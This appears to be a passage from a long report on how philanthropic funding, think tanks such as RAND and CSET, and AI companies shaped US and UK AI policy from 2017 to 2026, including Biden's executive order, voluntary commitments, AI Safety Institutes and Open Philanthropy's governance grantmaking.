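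The cloud provision had an older source, which Biden's order cites. On 19 January 2021, Donald Trump signed an order on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Biden's order took its definitions of cloud services from Trump's order and extended that order's approach to AI training. RAND's recommendation may have encouraged the extension, but officials already had a legal model for it.

The focus on computing power also had supporters inside the White House well before 2023. Ben Buchanan, who became a special adviser on AI there, came from Matheny's old centre, CSET. He said in ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that a small group who arrived in 2021 were already convinced that computing power was central to AI. The group had drawn on a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others on "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing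 power. In the summer of 2020, Buchanan had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. The group spent 2021 and 2022 getting restrictions on chip exports to China adopted, and finished the month before ChatGPT came out.

Buchanan was mainly talking about the chip restrictions, so the interview doesn't show where the reporting thresholds came from. But officials who had held this view for two or three years did not need RAND to convince them that computing power needed monitoring. RAND could offer them specifics, such as a threshold number of operations, a list of things to report and the DNA measures, when Biden was telling his staff to move faster than government normally does. RAND's role was close to that of Kingdon's advocate with a solution ready. The proposal didn't have to pass a committee or win 60 votes in the Senate,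 and it went to officials who already broadly agreed with it.

### When the money came

The timing of Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, which critics of the order emphasized, does not fit a simple story in which the money bought the order. The reported totals also count different grants. Politico's figure of more than $15 million, which VentureBeat repeated, covers the two grants from the spring, $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Cruz's figure of $16 million leaves out the biosecurity grant and includes a later one for $10.5 million. Altogether, RAND received $26 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023.

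Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023) dates the $10.5 million gift to October, the month Biden signed the order. Matheny was free to decide how to spend it, and he chose a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. Almost none of this spending could have affected the order, which was nearly finished by then.

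The $5.5 million in April is a more plausible cause, since it came six months earlier and could have paid for some of the summer's work. But it went to people who were already arguing for such policies. Matheny had asked the Senate in March to consider tracking AI hardware, and Alstott's licensing plan was already circulating in Congress that April. At most, the money let them do more, and RAND, with its large government contracts, might have found the staff time without it.

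Their standing came from earlier jobs. Besides working at CSET and in the White House, Matheny had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that he gave the House Science Committee. Alstott had also worked at IARPA. Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's record in these posts as a reason for another $2.5 million gift in 2024.

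But some of that reputation came from its own earlier spending. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million in grants, almost all of the centre's funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Documents the newspaper obtained show that Matheny, once in the White House, brought Buchanan over from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it, so philanthropy did not fund the post. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. CSET's main contribution was giving people like him somewhere to work on AI and national security when few others were interested.

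This is reasonable evidence that money spent on people and institutions before 2023 did more to influence the order than money spent during the surge. Matheny had argued for this strategy in 2017, when he told an effective altruism audience that even "fairly junior positions" in government could have great influence. By 2021 he was working in the White House and hiring. A funder who started in April 2023 could not have reproduced that by October, however much they spent.

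Matheny's career is weaker evidence that doubling the early spending would have doubled the influence. The US government, not a philanthropist, employed him at IARPA, and as a former head of that agency he might well have reached the White House without CSET. Critics and admirers both cite his career because it went so well, and a second centre would not necessarily have found someone as successful. CSET's $97 million also paid for a great deal of research and many other careers, and nobody has shown how much of that spending mattered to the order.

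### After Trump revoked the order

The Commerce Department's reporting rule applied to companies for about a year, and a statute would have been much harder to remove. Agencies told the White House by 29 January 2024 that they had completed all the actions due within 90 days, MeriTalk reported, and these would have included the reporting duty. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. A few days later he signed another order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), telling officials to review everything agencies had done under the first.

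The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST just after the order, partly to do the testing work that the order had assigned to NIST. By December 2023 the House Science Committee was already worried about the influence of groups like RAND on that work, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). The institute survived with a different emphasis, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

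The centre still examines models before their release if the companies agree. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to this on 5 May 2026, although the Commerce Department later removed the details from its website, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026). CNAS (2025) had earlier called the existing arrangements insufficient because technical expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies and the government was trying to catch up.

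Trump's order on advanced AI, which the White House released on 2 June 2026, kept to the voluntary approach. An earlier version disclaimed any mandatory authority but still fell through after last-minute phone calls, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. The final version involved no compulsory licensing or clearance, according to the official fact sheet, as reported in The Blaze's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026). Officials are again interested in testing powerful models before release, but the legal duty to report has not come back.

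It is harder to credit the order with changes in company practice. In December 2023, seven weeks after Biden signed it, OpenAI published a framework for testing its models for catastrophic risks and limiting the release of those it judged too dangerous. But leading companies had promised safety measures before the order, and they kept testing their models after Trump revoked it, so the order was at most one influence among several.

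The threshold itself has lasted best. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase that appears in Biden's order. The matching phrase makes it very likely that California's drafters copied the order, whether or not the White House had taken the number from Matheny. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same number. Both states adopted a figure that the order had meant to be provisional, but neither adopted its separate threshold for biological models. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

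## Why did governments rely on AI companies for technical advice?

In 2023, officials in Washington and London took much of their technical advice from the companies they were thinking of regulating, because outside experts lacked information the companies had. RAND could give the White House a compute threshold and a list of things for companies to report, but it could not say what the next model would be able to do or which test results the companies had kept to themselves.

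### What the companies had

Governments understood earlier technologies better because they had paid for them. Ben Buchanan made this point in *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, near the end of his time as Biden's AI adviser. The Defense Department, and to some degree the intelligence agencies, had funded the early work on nuclear technology, space, radar, the internet and the microprocessor, which gave officials close contact with the inventors and some power over what they built. Private investors paid for frontier AI. Buchanan was glad that taxpayers did not have to, but he thought many officials understood it less well than their predecessors had understood the earlier technologies. He added that the government had "very little control over what companies put out".

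Above all, officials lacked access to the models. A company can test a model before anyone outside sees it, with the safeguards removed, and then decide which results to publish. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence in the United States, cites one expert who said that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, even though other companies were still releasing some of that information. Universities could not easily make up for this, because they lacked the computing power to study large models and often depended on the companies for it.

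The companies also had the engineers. Britain's science department had one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived, and *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes how little technical knowledge there was around that person. James Phillips, a neuroscientist who joined Downing Street in 2020, found that technical expertise was "very often completely absent". When he met a group of MPs in 2021 to warn them that an AI model could reflect somebody else's politics, one of them asked him what AI was. After the government created the science department in 2023, many of its civil servants went for months without an office, an email address or equipment. Its advisers could not use the AI tools they were making policy about. One of Dunn's sources said that senior officials left technical questions to universities. Another said that the advisory bodies were full of professors and vice-chancellors and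 had few people from technology companies.

The catastrophic-risk community could supply some of the technical advice that governments lacked. Its researchers had spent years studying how a model might help a terrorist or escape human control, and RAND's testimony shows that they could turn this work into specific proposals. But the community had only about 100 governance staff worldwide, and its technical researchers could test an unreleased model only if a company let them. A large company could have an engineer who had worked on the model meet with an official the same week.

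### From private briefings to public promises

AI companies were warning governments in private before most of the public warnings of 2023. They were the first to persuade some officials that there was a problem, and they were also best placed to explain it. Henry de Zoete, who joined Downing Street in 2022 and had once worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley, told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently visited the White House and said they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks the models might pose. De Zoete arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Rishi Sunak and played him a convincing voice deepfake. This is Dunn's account, which relies heavily on anonymous former officials but fits the later public record.

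The public meetings began on 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met four chief executives: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped in. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems were safe and worked properly, and how to protect them from attackers. The administration described the meeting as part of a wider effort to consult campaigners, researchers and civil rights groups, but the participant list includes nobody from those groups.

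Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks from disinformation to "existential threats" and mentioned voluntary measures the companies were considering. The three CEOs also agreed to work closely with Britain's new taskforce. Because the statement was joint, the companies had a part in how the British government described the danger.

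On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There were eight, which fall into three groups:

- Safety: let independent experts try to make models misbehave, and share information about risks with governments and other companies.
- Security: invest in cybersecurity, and encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses.
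- Public trust: watermark AI-generated content, report on inappropriate uses and bias, research the risks to society, and use the most advanced models on major social problems.

The White House asked for the commitments and wrote the document, according to Gulf News, which reported on a draft the day before. But much of the content came from the companies, because the package formalised and expanded steps that major firms were already taking, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* noted. It is unclear how much of the wording the companies negotiated, but one apparent change favoured them. Gulf News reported that the draft covered the most powerful existing models as well as future ones. The final version excluded models already on sale and applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in *Do AI Companies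 Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories on 12 September, and this time it defined the frontier as each company's own best model. Most of the newcomers were well behind OpenAI, so they would have promised very little if the frontier had been the best model in the industry.

The commitments were weak in other ways. No outside body had to approve a model before release, and companies had to report risks such as bias but not remove them. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no measures for judging whether a company had kept its commitments, and the White House could not say when anyone would check. A report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser called the rules largely "the lowest common denominator" and said the companies were partly trying to forestall or shape legislation. Paul Scharre,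 in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), welcomed the commitments as a first step but wanted binding rules to follow.

The administration defended the voluntary commitments as faster than regulation. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, had said in June that regulation was slow and "we cannot afford to wait a year or two". He was right about Congress, which passed no regulation. The commitments were supposed to last until legislation replaced them, so they became a large part of what the government had to work with. Buchanan said that the G7 group of rich democracies built its code of conduct for AI developers "heavily upon the voluntary commitments". The G7 released that code on the same day as Biden's executive order. The commitments had started from what American companies were already doing, and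 within about three months they were the basis of an international agreement.

Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the safe development of the most capable models. Amazon and Inflection had signed the commitments but did not join, according to e-Discovery Team (2023), a blog for lawyers. Through the Forum, members could agree on safety practices and present them to governments as the industry's view. A technical expert told Wei and colleagues that apparent industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it.

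### The policy teams came later

OpenAI got this access with hardly any policy staff. Its global affairs team had three people at the start of 2023 and 35 by June 2024, with plans for 50 by the end of that year, according to company figures given to the *Financial Times* and cited in Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*. (McAleese's estimate of ten non-technical people at OpenAI in 2022 covers AI safety work, including research, rather than global affairs.) At the start of the policy window, the Centre for the Governance of AI had more people working on the subject than OpenAI had in global affairs. OpenAI's advantage came from its models and its chief executive, and a non-profit could not have matched it by hiring more analysts.

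OpenAI also spent more on lobbying. *AI Lobby Expands* reported from disclosure forms that the company spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $800,000 in the first half of 2024, about six times the 2023 rate. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) put the first quarter at $340,000, which leaves about $460,000 for the second. OpenAI's contract lobbyists increased from three to 15, including former senator Norm Coleman. *OpenAI prioritizes global lobbying* (Crowley, 2024) reported that by June 2024 the lobbying team had, or was about to hire, staff in the United States, Belgium, Britain, Ireland, France, Singapore, India and Brazil.

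The growth has continued. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had recruited lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI hired three people to work on state policy, including Jessica Schumer, an Obama administration veteran and the daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer, who ran the Insight Forums.

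Some of the companies' experts came from the catastrophic-risk community, and a few people had worked with companies, funders and governments. Paul Christiano ran a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models follow human intentions. He was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to The Citizens, a campaign group that attacked the British taskforce for such ties. He left OpenAI in 2021, advised the taskforce in 2023 and then went to work for the US AI Safety Institute. It would be partly true to call his advice industry influence, the community's influence or the independent expertise that governments needed. Amodei's advice is hard to classify for the same reason, since he had worked on AI safety for years before he sat in the Cabinet Room as the head of a company.

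People have also moved from government to the companies. An expert told Wei and colleagues that Chuck Schumer's top aide had gone to Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the first Insight Forum. Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025. ACOBA, the official committee that vets former ministers' jobs, examined the appointment in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025). Sunak had never met Anthropic alone while in office, the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company, and he said he would give the money to a charity he and his wife had founded. The committee concluded that the job could not reasonably be seen as a reward, but it still worried about unfair access and barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic for two years after leaving office. Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley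 summit, took a job at Anthropic in 2026. openDemocracy reported that he was giving up the chair of a government research agency but would stay for six months, with access to confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy.

### Were the companies capturing policy?

Critics feared what is usually called regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define this as a policy going against the public interest because industry influenced the people who made it. Under this definition, it isn't capture when a company persuades an official to adopt a good rule, or when officials adopt a bad rule without industry influence.

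The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and a few experts in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

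| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Officials' respect for technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Several of these channels depend on companies knowing more than the government does. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over engineering details, and compared this to disputing military strategy with generals who have all the statistics. Another interviewee thought that the voluntary commitments and companies' own safety policies effectively set the agenda for regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask the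 people who know, and that those people have a stake in the answer.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority worried about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against their rivals, although the popular charge is that market leaders ask for strict licences to keep out competitors. One of the three thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run might cost a billion dollars anyway. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, agrees that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would also try to sway a regulator, since AI threatens their incomes. Some companies that accused others of capture had their own interest in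 avoiding regulation.

The counts in the table show which channels experts had in mind, not how much each channel changed a law. The sample was small and included people the researchers knew or could easily reach, and showing the experts a list may have prompted some answers. The study looked for harmful influence and deliberately excluded cases where industry's involvement helped. It came from RAND, which had itself been advising the White House.

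*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, reached a much harsher conclusion from different evidence. The paper analysed news articles about major international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, it identified 27 patterns of corporate influence, many of them familiar from the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries. News coverage is good evidence of what companies say in public and what journalists find suspicious, but poor evidence of why an official chose a particular clause. Finding that out would require seeing the drafts or talking to the people who wrote them.

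### Asking for regulation in public

Company advice in 2023 was often well informed, and much of it favoured regulation. Altman asked Congress to introduce licensing. Employees of AI companies supported the safety practices in GovAI's survey more strongly than academics did, and several helped write the most careful regulatory proposal of that summer. The companies also disagreed with each other. A former British official remembered Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining that Sunak's focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Meta would have had no reason to object if the companies had all wanted to use talk of catastrophe to win favourable rules.

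OpenAI's dealings with the European Union are the best-known reason for doubting what companies said in public. In June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate testimony, Billy Perrigo of TIME reported on European Commission documents showing that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. This mattered because the EU's AI Act places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Wei and colleagues cite Perrigo's report when they observe that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

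OpenAI could consistently hold both positions, favouring strict rules for future models and light ones for present products. Its European argument concerned a weaker model than GPT-4, and Altman wanted licences only for the most capable systems. But a senator who heard only Altman's testimony would have got a misleading idea of what OpenAI wanted from legislators.

Other companies also lobbied on the AI Act. Two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Another interviewee reported that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

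### Governments hire their own testers

The British and American governments tried to reduce their dependence through their AI Safety Institutes, which employed people to test models. Each institute could hire researchers who had worked at the frontier of AI, and each also had something the companies lacked. Buchanan said company employees told him they had little expertise in how AI might affect biological threats, a subject the government had studied for a very long time. The US institute could call on specialists from the Departments of Energy and Defense.

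Neither institute could require a company to hand over a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised the British taskforce "early or priority access" in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements with the American institute. When Buchanan spoke in December 2024, the American institute had tested an OpenAI system released only days earlier. He stressed that the arrangement was entirely voluntary. This helped the institute start without a law, but it also meant a company could withdraw if testing became inconvenient.

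Anthropic was at once a possible supplier to the British government, a research partner and a company whose products the government tested. Fortune (2025) reported that on one day in February 2025, the government renamed its AI testing body the AI Security Institute, dropped the body's work on social harms such as bias and misinformation, and announced an agreement with Anthropic. The company would explore how its model Claude could improve public services and would work with the institute on evaluating AI's capabilities and risks.

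By Dunn's account, the British institute is still regarded as a global leader in its field, but technical knowledge has not spread far through the rest of the state. A lobbyist for a large technology company guessed that about 30 members of Parliament really understood AI. Dunn also found more than £476 million in government contracts for AI consultancy, mostly since 2022. The Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty have all placed staff in the department that makes AI policy, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. Ministers also still turn to the same executives. Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence, spoke to Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024 about how AI could bring growth and a more productive state. Both briefings may have been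 accurate, but each covered what the prime minister most wanted to know about, and a government with few experts of its own is badly placed to notice what an adviser leaves out.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework sets terms for the government to examine models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finished it in August but did not publish it, and the threshold for which models it covers is classified. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. In 2023, by contrast, outside researchers could read the voluntary commitments and point out what was missing.

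## Why did funders spend slowly on AI governance before 2023?

Officials relied on the companies partly because there were few independent experts to ask, and philanthropists could have paid for more experts. Open Philanthropy wanted to spend faster but held back because it did not know which policies would help, could find few people to work that out, and expected the decisive years to come later. Then, in 2022, its assets fell by about half and another large funder collapsed.

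### What the grant lists add up to

Nobody has published a clean yearly series of AI governance grants for 2015 to 2022. The closest substitute is a footnote in Luke Muehlhauser's essay for Open Philanthropy, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). He listed 37 grants made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, which he defined broadly, to include companies' own rules as well as laws. He guessed whether governance accounted for less than 35% of each grant, 35% to 90%, or more than 90%. These guesses had no official role in budgeting, and the list doesn't include grant amounts.

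| Year | Grants over 90% governance | Grants partly for governance | Amounts that can be established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 2016 | 1 | 3 | None |
| 2017 | 3 | 3 | $30 million to OpenAI, of which $10.5 to $27 million was for governance |
| 2018 | 3 | 4 | None |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | $55 million to CSET |
| 2020 | 14 | 3 | None |
| 2021 | No list | No list | $46.9 million to CSET |
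| 2022 | No list | No list | About $24 million in all |

The OpenAI entry shows how much estimates of governance spending depend on classification. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years to a laboratory that mostly did technical research. The grant also put Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board, where he would help oversee safety and governance. Muehlhauser put the governance share at 35% to 90%, a difference of $16.5 million.

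The 2022 figure of $24 million also depends on a judgement about which grants to count. It covers nine awards that look like governance work, and is about a third of the $72 million that Open Philanthropy awarded for AI risk that year. More than half of it is one grant of $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends and impacts. Without that grant, the total would be about $11 million. Keeping it and also counting the forecasting groups Epoch AI and AI Impacts would raise the total to about $27 million.

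A few large grants dominate the whole period. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) says the $55 million grant in 2019 was for five years, so CSET had about $11 million a year to spend, but the grant lists assign all of it to January 2019. The 2021 figure combines $38.92 million from Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* with $8 million from Good Ventures' record of the January 2021 grant, bringing CSET's total to $101.9 million. The $97 million reported in the press appears to leave out the January 2021 grant and use a slightly higher figure for August. CSET received about three tenths of the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had given to the whole field by 2023. Adding the OpenAI grant brings the share to two fifths.

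Independent tallies don't isolate spending on AI governance. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022) covers 107 grants in the funder's whole AI-risk category, including technical research, and adjusts them for inflation. Its fitted line rises by $9.3 million a year from 2015 to 2021. But there are only seven yearly totals, and large grants make them vary widely, so a slope at least that far from zero would appear by chance about 11% of the time even if there were no underlying trend. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) sorts money by broad cause and groups AI governance with technical AI research and pandemic prevention.

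The underlying records also change. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* now lists $16.6 million for a set of alignment projects from April 2022, up from $14.5 million in an earlier copy. It also now classifies a university course as AI risk that it previously classified as community growth. The tallies also leave out donors outside the community, such as the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University* grant gave CSET $2 million in 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity.

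The funder gave more than $100 million to one think tank, but its spending on AI governance was still slower than it wanted. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that ever since the governance programme began in about 2015, it had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as it would have liked.

### The Nunn–Lugar precedent

Muehlhauser opened his 2020 essay with a case in which preparation proved extremely useful. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities. Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, pointed out that even if the Soviets kept control of 99% of their weapons, they could still lose as many as 250.

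The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the problem, and Ash Carter and several colleagues wrote a report for it. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, whose staff were already working on a similar plan. After the meeting, Carter and three of the senators' aides stayed behind to draft a bill. Nunn recalled that the senators then brought in others and built a consensus within three or four weeks.

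The resulting law provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

Carter's group had most of what Kingdon's theory calls for: a finished analysis, access to two influential senators, and aides who knew how to write a law. But Open Philanthropy offered the story only as an example of how much good governance can do, and Muehlhauser added that he was not suggesting AI risks resembled stray warheads. An important difference is that Carter could be confident that fewer unguarded warheads would be a good thing, while Open Philanthropy was unsure whether most AI policies would be. The case is also a famous success, so it doesn't show how often foundations pay for reports that nobody uses.

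### Grants that might do harm

Muehlhauser gave the example of tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe. It might lower the risk of catastrophe, presumably by making companies there more careful, or raise it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. He was just as unsure about speeding up AI. The faster economic growth might make politics less zero-sum, but people would have less time to work out how to manage the technology safely.

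This is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action would help or harm on balance. It is different from doubting whether an action will succeed, and it is worse for a funder. Open Philanthropy showed why with two imaginary grants of $1 million each, measured in units of social benefit:

- The first has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.
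- The second has a 40% chance of achieving nothing, a 40% chance of producing 100 units and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The second grant is twice as likely to do good as harm, but is worth only half as much as the first. A funder willing to pay up to $40,000 per unit would make the first grant and refuse the second. If the second grant's chance of harm rose to 40%, its expected value would be zero.

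Open Philanthropy describes its approach as "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for a few enormous successes. This works when a failed grant only wastes its money, but much less well when failures cancel out successes. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical alignment research.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not alone show that waiting was right. A funder that is unsure whether a grant would do good or harm should wait if it expects to learn more and the opportunity will still be there later. By 2021 Muehlhauser himself was not sure that several years of research had clarified much.

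Open Philanthropy had this worry even about its largest governance grant, made to CSET in 2019. It warned that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might bring it about by drawing attention to AI and security. It made the grant anyway because it trusted CSET to be careful. It also expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI kept progressing quickly. Open Philanthropy had therefore roughly foreseen the situation of 2023 four years earlier, and had funded CSET to give advice without deciding what that advice should be.

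### Three bottlenecks

In 2021 Muehlhauser gave a fuller explanation to readers who already knew effective altruism, stressing that the views were his own. He named three bottlenecks:

1. There were too few suitable people. He guessed that a few thousand people in the world cared mainly about humanity's long-run future, working from an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists and a survey in which 40% ranked that cause first. For comparison, the United States has about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. Only a fraction of those few thousand had the skills and experience for AI governance.
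2. There was no agreement on which intermediate goals to pursue. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing them with experienced colleagues. They disagreed even about whether slower progress in AI would be safer, and he thought there might be less consensus than a few years before.
3. The research that might settle such questions was hard to delegate. A specialist who did not share the concern with the very long run would tend to approach a question from a different angle. In a minority of cases, publishing the research could itself be dangerous.

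Each bottleneck made the others worse. If Muehlhauser had known that, say, licensing was a good idea, he could have paid any competent person to work on it, whatever their motives. To find out whether it was, he needed researchers who shared his concerns, and there were hardly any. The great majority of his governance grants already went to people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to this way of thinking and might never have heard of it.

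He did not think everyone had to agree before Open Philanthropy could act, but he took the disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard. He also thought the problem was worse in AI governance than in pandemic prevention, another area Open Philanthropy funded. When a grant fell below its bar for expected benefit per dollar, Open Philanthropy preferred to spend the money on another cause or save it for a better grant later.

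Staff time also limited Open Philanthropy's spending on governance, which varied from year to year with the time staff could spare and the opportunities they found. Berger reported that its grantmaking on all catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff only doubled. The average employee was therefore handling over three times as much grantmaking, and governance grants that needed long investigation had to compete with other work for their time.

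### Was the work intractable or neglected?

In 2021, a reader who had helped governments with long-term decisions disagreed with Muehlhauser. The reader thought that choosing intermediate goals was quite feasible and that almost nobody had tried. A serious attempt would have produced things like lists of plausible goals, descriptions of possible near-term futures, and crisis exercises, but the reader had seen very little of this. Staff at several research groups, including GovAI and CSET, had also told the reader that this kind of policy research was not happening and was a job for some other organisation.

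The reader also offered an intermediate goal, that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions when the time came. It followed that armed forces buying AI should have clear lines of responsibility, and that any regulation should rely on experts and judge outcomes.

Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work over the years, but much of it was private, and it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already favour its conclusions. Even the goal of making governments better informed about AI lacked general support. Some people thought it could do harm, and others doubted it would matter much. The reader was pleased that the work existed but still surprised by the lack of progress, and wanted more of the work to be public.

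Both had a point. The reader's goal was modest, and Open Philanthropy was already paying for something like it through CSET. It would not have shown whether to license GPT-4. But private work that fails to persuade is weak evidence that a problem is intractable, because outsiders cannot find the mistakes, build on the useful parts or try the proposals on officials. The 2022 survey of intermediate goals was a more systematic attempt, but access to it was also restricted at first.

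### What the money went to instead

In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals because its expectations about their effects were still changing. It therefore favoured grants that looked useful under many policies.

Some of the money went to research, at GovAI for example, on where AI was heading and which policies might help. Some went to finding better ways to make sure that advanced AI systems would behave as intended, one of the few goals Muehlhauser was fairly confident about. Most of the rest went to field-building, meaning training, careers, networks and institutions. The 2020 list includes scholarships, careers advice from 80,000 Hours, and three grants to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Muehlhauser singled out the Wilson Center's AI seminars for congressional and executive-branch staff, and some members of Congress, as work that had probably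 helped. Open Philanthropy gave the centre another $2 million for AI policy training in January 2022, so some congressional staff could learn about AI at its expense well before ChatGPT.

Advocacy played a much smaller part. The Future of Life Institute received four of the 37 grants, but Muehlhauser put the governance share of each below 35%. He put the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns on digital rights, in the middle band.

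Funders were not as cautious about field-building. In 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded about $72 million to expand the part of effective altruism concerned with the long-run future, three times as much as it gave to AI governance. These awards included $8.9 million for a shared workspace at Harvard Square and $5 million for scholarships and a summer programme for students. Recruiting able people seemed good whichever policies turned out to be right, although it too may do more harm than good if the recruits go on to speed up AI.

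This strategy produced CSET, which by 2021 could survive without its founder, Jason Matheny. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. But it gave the centre the $38.92 million in August 2021, after he had left for the White House. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded him, recalled the first grant as "basically a risk" that had worked.

### Expecting the decisive years after 2025

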